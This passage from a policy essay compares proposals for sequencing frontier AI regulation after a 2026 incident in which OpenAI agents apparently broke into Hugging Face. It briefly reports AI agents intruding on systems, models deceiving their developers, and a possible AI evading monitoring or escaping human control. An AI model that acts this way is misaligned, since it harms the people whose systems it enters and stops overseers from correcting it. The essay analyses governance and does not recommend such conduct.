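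This shift may have causes other than the break-in. The coalition also cited whistleblowers in its letter, and legislators had seen from the June order what happens when officials act without a procedure. A bill that lets the government block models may even reduce coercion if officials have to follow published criteria instead of sending private letters.

Federal legislation stayed limited, but informal White House pressure on companies grew considerably. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration's SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They also describe MONITOR's licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration was already doing.

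### California's response

California moved faster, though most of its plans are not yet law. In September, Governor Newsom issued an executive order that asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and told state agencies to speed up work on two laws he had recently signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that check AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Legislators introduced both bills in early 2025, so they were not originally a response to the break-in.

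On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A lawsuit can be very costly, but OpenAI will be able to see the allegations and answer them before a judge, which Anthropic could not do before it had to withdraw its models.

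Two days later, the state published its recommendations. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists four main changes:

- The state, instead of each company, would set minimum safety standards.
- Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and use.
- Companies would have to report more incidents and have verified plans for shutting models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
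- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

These recommendations include some of what Klonick wants and some of what she warns against. Testing during development would cover the kind of internal experiment that went wrong at OpenAI. The shutdown power is the blunt remedy she fears, and its severity would depend on how legislators define an emergency. The limit on self-improvement addresses a danger that played no part in the break-in, so the incident seems to have created an opportunity for a broader program.

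Politics also influenced how Newsom presented the plan. He accused Trump of leaving AI regulation to the companies, which is hard to reconcile with the order that had shut down two of Anthropic's models in June.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Federal order on voluntary testing | June 2 | In force, voluntary for companies |
| Export controls on Fable and Mythos | June 12 | Lifted on June 30 |
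| AI Kill Switch Act | July 22 | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | July 23, later revised | Proposal |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed by September | Law |
| California's executive order | September | Directs state agencies, not companies |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | November 16 | Undecided |
| California's recommendations | November 18 | Proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | November 19 (outline) | Discussion draft |
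| MONITOR Act | Early December | Proposal |
| White House deadline for hiring auditors | December 31 | Set by the White House, not by statute |

### Whether California's early law softened its later demands

California's transparency law, SB 53, had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If light early rules make later emergency measures less coercive, California's demands after the break-in should have been milder than those of governments without such a law.

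There is some evidence that California reacted calmly. The state issued no emergency order against a company, spent months consulting experts and published its ideas before turning them into law. But SB 53 may not be the reason. The incident hurt nobody, and Newsom was asking for new shutdown powers partly because the state didn't already have them.

The content of the recommendations suggests that SB 53 was a step toward stricter rules. SB 53 lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, while the recommendations would give that decision to the state. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and the recommendations go further by letting the state order a shutdown. Newsom's office describes the changes as strengthening the existing framework, much as Congress built the select-agent laws of 2001 and 2002 on its lighter rule of 1996. People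 who fear that small rules lead to stricter ones can reasonably count this as evidence.

However, the federal bills moved in much the same direction, even though Congress had no transparency law to build on. By December they also included a regulator, outside evaluation and the power to block dangerous models. The break-in and public worry about AI therefore seem to have mattered more than SB 53 did. But SB 53 may also have influenced the federal bills, because members of Congress read California's laws and borrow from them, and Jacobs and Schiff both represent the state.

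The EU's rules for general-purpose models were already binding when the summer's incidents occurred. Its AI Office responded by investigating OpenAI and Anthropic under those rules, without an emergency order. This is consistent with the case for early rules, but the office may have lacked the means to do anything harsher, since it had few staff, its powers were new, and neither company is European.

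## Proposals for ordering AI control requirements

Most people who want to regulate frontier AI accept that the requirements can't all take effect at once. They disagree about which should come first and what should trigger the next. Experience in other fields suggests four ways such a sequence can fail: mistaken rules become locked in, industries weaken useful ones, companies drop promises that become expensive, and officials issue arbitrary orders. Each main proposal guards against one of these failures but usually makes another more likely.

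### Amodei's staged plan

In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted laws to require little more than transparency. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that people could already see that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but they did not know how best to test for that danger or prevent it. He argues that a detailed law would probably have created pointless work and missed the real risks.

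Anthropic ran into this problem with its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei writes that if a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that turn out to matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest dangers are missing from the list. A company can rewrite its list much more easily than a legislature can amend a law. He therefore wanted developers to disclose their tests and report incidents first, so that legislators could use the evidence to write narrower rules later.

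By June 2026 he thought the evidence existed, mainly because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had shown that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. He now compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes that qualified outsiders test each one for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those dangers, and with protections against political favoritism. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would cover models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, if the developer had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The accompanying framework, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also require developers to protect their systems against insiders.

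Amodei expected that stricter measures might follow if AI became more like nuclear material than aircraft, but he warned against getting "ahead of ourselves". Within three months, in September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misbehaving agents could do. He proposed first putting outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, and then seeking agreements on the pace of progress, initially among democracies and later with authoritarian governments. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful ones go wrong.

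In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a way to pace progress generally. Congress had not yet enacted what he had asked for in June. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the outlook to change when Democrats take control of both houses in January.

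The plan is meant to avoid lock-in. The transparency stage does this well, but the testing stage is riskier. A statutory list of four dangers limits what officials can do, but it is also the kind of fixed list Amodei warns about. The revenue and spending conditions would exempt small companies, even one that trained a dangerous model cheaply. Transparency also did less to justify the next stage than Amodei had hoped. He changed his mind because of a discovery about Anthropic's own model and a break-in that the victim disclosed first, and disclosure laws had little to do with either.

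Critics also suspect that the plan would favor the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. Fixed costs would also weigh more heavily on smaller companies. Testing that cost $20 million a year would take 4% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but only 0.04% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, although Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably to the September essay.

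Some details of the plan are hard to explain as self-protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted to protect itself would probably ask for one national rule and a liability shield. The suspicion of self-protection is stronger for pacing, because rivals who agree on how fast to improve their products may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei accepts that some of this coordination would need government support.

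### Commitments with triggers

Amodei decided for himself when the evidence justified each new stage. Legislators or companies could instead decide this in advance by setting a trigger, a condition that brings a stricter requirement into force once a model meets it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

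Such a commitment consists of a threshold, a test and required safeguards. The threshold is a dangerous ability, such as advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The test shows whether a model has that ability or is close to it. If it does, the developer must have the safeguards in place. In this example, they must reliably stop even determined users from getting the advice and make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model. A developer that can't meet these requirements must not release the model or even store it.

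It is difficult to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Ideally, some untrained people would try with the model's help and others would try without it, but nobody could allow that. Researchers can instead set people harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, or quiz the model on biology. A model that does badly on an easy quiz is unlikely to be a good adviser, but a good score doesn't prove that it would be one. Testers can also underestimate a model by prompting it badly, or overestimate it because it has memorized the answers. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, has warned that these tests are not on track to play the role people expect.

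Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards become compulsory before the dangerous ability arrives. The right size depends on how fast models improve. Suppose that some measure of the ability doubles every $d$ months, that developers test every $t$ months, and that the safeguards take $b$ months to build. To be ready in time, they have to set the trigger at or below this fraction of the dangerous level:

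$$2^{-(t+b)/d}.$$

If the ability doubles every 8 months, tests take place every 4 months and the safeguards take a year to build, the trigger should be set at a quarter of the dangerous level. If the doubling time falls to 4 months, it should be set at a sixteenth. A trigger that was cautious when legislators wrote it could therefore become too high if the ability starts doubling faster.

People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on the same trigger for controls. Those who think the danger will never come expect to do little more than run the tests. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky proposed six abilities that might serve as triggers. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he favored adopting imperfect measures early and improving them often. That approach suits a company's own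 policy better than a statute.

Voluntary commitments have a poor record. Karnofsky's 2024 explanation cited Anthropic's promise to pause as an example, and Anthropic dropped it about seventeen months later. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a commitment that people might have written in 2020, to pause development if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have now done these things, or nearly done them, and development has continued. The argument relies on hindsight, since nobody made that commitment and deception by weak models did little damage. But it suggests that people can get used to warning signs that would once have alarmed them. A law could make triggers binding, but someone other than the developer would then have to measure whether they had been met.

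### Agreed limits and the choice of yardstick

On the same day as Amodei's latest proposal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide triggers. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that cautious companies will fall behind without shared rules, and says it paused work on its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost".

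Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, companies could break their promises as easily as they could under the Seoul commitments. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already argued in September that voluntary commitments should become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies (Mink, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*).

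Pachocki also proposed the yardstick, a measure called perplexity. It shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If the model gives probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$ to the $n$ pieces of text that actually come next,

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1p_2\cdots p_n}\right)^{1/n}.$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits than training compute, because it also reflects more efficient methods.

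Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of this one. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. The Chinese outlet ifeng's report on the reply (2026) gives his examples:

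| OpenAI model | Text prediction after pretraining | Anthropic's score for overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Worse than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Companies could also change their training in ways that worsened their perplexity scores without weakening their models. A limit might also push them toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions.

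A perplexity limit could still slow progress considerably. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open reasoning models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, two years of progress under a limit would equal about one year without it. But the companies would probably put more effort into the unrestricted parts of training, so the slowdown could be smaller.

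Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers but harder to measure in a way that rivals would accept. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers regulating assessed risk directly, for example by requiring each company to keep existential risk below 1% a month, but acknowledges that such assessments are subjective. That limit would still allow a risk of about 11% a year. Companies can game a simple number, but relying on a judgment about risk gives the assessor a lot of discretion.

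### Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

Whoever sets these limits will sometimes get them wrong. In *Sunsetting as an Adaptive Strategy* (2021), Romano and the ecologist Simon Levin proposed expiry dates as one remedy. They argue that nobody can reliably predict how a rule will work in a complex, changing system, and that an expiry date makes legislators reconsider rules that would otherwise survive through inertia.

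Legislators may renew a mistaken rule, though. Congress put expiry dates on sixteen surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001 and made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. If a rule expires every five years and legislators renew a mistaken one with probability $q$, it lasts $5/(1-q)$ years on average. To keep that average below the limit of about eight years in the earlier invented example, legislators would have to let mistaken rules lapse more than five-eighths of the time.

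Expiry dates can also end useful rules. A federal program to protect high-risk chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023, after one senator blocked an extension that the House had approved by 409 votes to 1. A sunset clause may therefore reduce lock-in while making useful safeguards more likely to lapse.

A scheduled review keeps a rule in force while officials reconsider it, but legislators can ignore the result. One compromise is to let only the details expire. For example, a law could make the duty to test models permanent but let the compute threshold lapse every two years, with an agency's recommended replacement taking effect unless legislators rejected it.

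### Licensed private verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments decide what outcomes regulation should achieve and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and could update them without waiting for a legislature. Amodei accepts this as one way to run his mandatory tests, and California's SB 813 creates a framework for organizations of this kind.

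This design should reduce lock-in, but verification could become lax if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, as sellers of mortgage securities did with the credit-rating agencies. A government could revoke a lax verifier's license, but only if it detected the problem.

There may also be too few developers to support a healthy market for verifiers. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. If two verifiers shared five clients, one would have at most two, and could lose half its revenue by failing one of them. The institute suggests that government testers might be faster. But it examined a proposal in which the government's evaluator could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. If the agency were understaffed, the test would become almost meaningless without being repealed.

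### Emergency powers written in advance

Tests before release won't catch every danger, so governments will probably want a way to stop a model quickly. In June 2026 American officials did this by private letter. A law written in advance could specify what evidence officials need, who decides and how companies can appeal.

American food law offers a model. Since 2011 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to order a recall when food has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. It must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. The FDA did not issue such an order until 2018, so officials who have a strong power don't necessarily use it often.

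| Element | Food-recall law | A possible law for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Written test results showing that the model adds substantially to the danger from models already available |
| Decision-maker | The head of the agency | One named official, advised by government testers |
| Time limit | No fixed limit | 14 days, which a judge may extend once |
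| Appeal | Hearing within two days | Hearing within two days, then a court that can examine secret evidence |
| Rehearsal | Not required | Yearly exercises with developers |

The evidence should compare the model with others because blocking one model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If testers needed several days to make that comparison, the law could allow a 48-hour suspension on weaker evidence. The 14-day limit is the same as the limit on temporary restraining orders that federal judges issue without notice to the other side. Rehearsal may do the most to make orders milder, because a company that has practiced could switch off one function or block one group of users instead of withdrawing the model from everyone.

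These rules are meant to prevent arbitrary orders, but they would fail if officials could still use export controls instead whenever the new procedure was inconvenient, so the law would have to prohibit that.

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson distrust this kind of discretion. After the June order, they wrote that the government should not hang a "Sword of Damocles" over every lab, with no indication of when or why it might fall, according to the R Street Institute. Published criteria would answer the complaint about unpredictability, but not the deeper objection that officials stretch the powers they have, as when they used a law passed after the September 11 attacks to regulate pipelines. But American officials have already found a way to block AI models, so declining to write a law leaves them with more discretion. Reducing that discretion would require Congress to restrict their existing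 powers.

### Resilience before restrictions

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, calls for more effort on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Examples include repairing software flaws faster and being able to produce vaccines quickly. The three consider resilience the most neglected defense. They accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to depend more on how fast people and organizations change.

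This approach reduces the risk of arbitrary orders because officials don't have to decide which models are too dangerous to release. It also protects against attackers who use models that no government can recall. Mistakes would do relatively little harm, since a hospital with secure computers benefits even if the feared AI attack never comes.

Resilience can still require coercion, as it did for pipeline operators after the Colonial Pipeline attack. Putting resilience first could move the burden from a few AI companies to thousands of hospitals, utilities and local governments. Resilience can also decay, because spending on preparation is easy to cut after several quiet years. It would offer less protection against an AI system that could find new weaknesses faster than people could repair them.

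### If the first catastrophe is irreversible

A gradual sequence depends on learning from failures that society survives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this won't work for AI that greatly exceeds human ability. Engineers usually make a dangerous technology safe by fixing its failures, but an AI system that escaped human control might leave nobody able to try again. Legislators could still be collecting incident reports when they need the strictest controls. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to stop anyone in the world from developing such systems.

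The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more transparency and spreading power among more companies and countries (Axios' *First look* (2026)). People inside AI companies share some of the concern. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Amodei still rejects an actual pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

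The risk left by a gradual sequence depends on whether warnings come and whether governments act on them. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an irreversible catastrophe without stricter rules, and an 80% chance that a smaller, visible failure would come before it. If governments always responded to the warning in time to prevent the catastrophe, the remaining risk would be 1%. If they did so only half the time, it would be 3%. The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence that warnings will come, but Congress's slow response is a reason to doubt that governments will act quickly.

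A worldwide halt would also be extremely coercive. Governments would have to monitor large computing centers everywhere, perhaps for decades, and find a way to deal with countries that refused. People could also die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure, and those deaths would be irreversible too. Researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ enormously, and there is no comparable past event to check them against. A halt is therefore hard to justify on present evidence to people who think the risk is small. Preparing for one is easier to justify, because governments could not quickly improvise a way to verify that other countries had stopped.

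A halt would also need a way to end. The biologists who called for the 1974 moratorium also called for a meeting early the next year, and that meeting replaced the moratorium. A halt that lasted until researchers had made superintelligence safe would have no set end date, and companies and governments could disagree for years about whether the researchers had succeeded.
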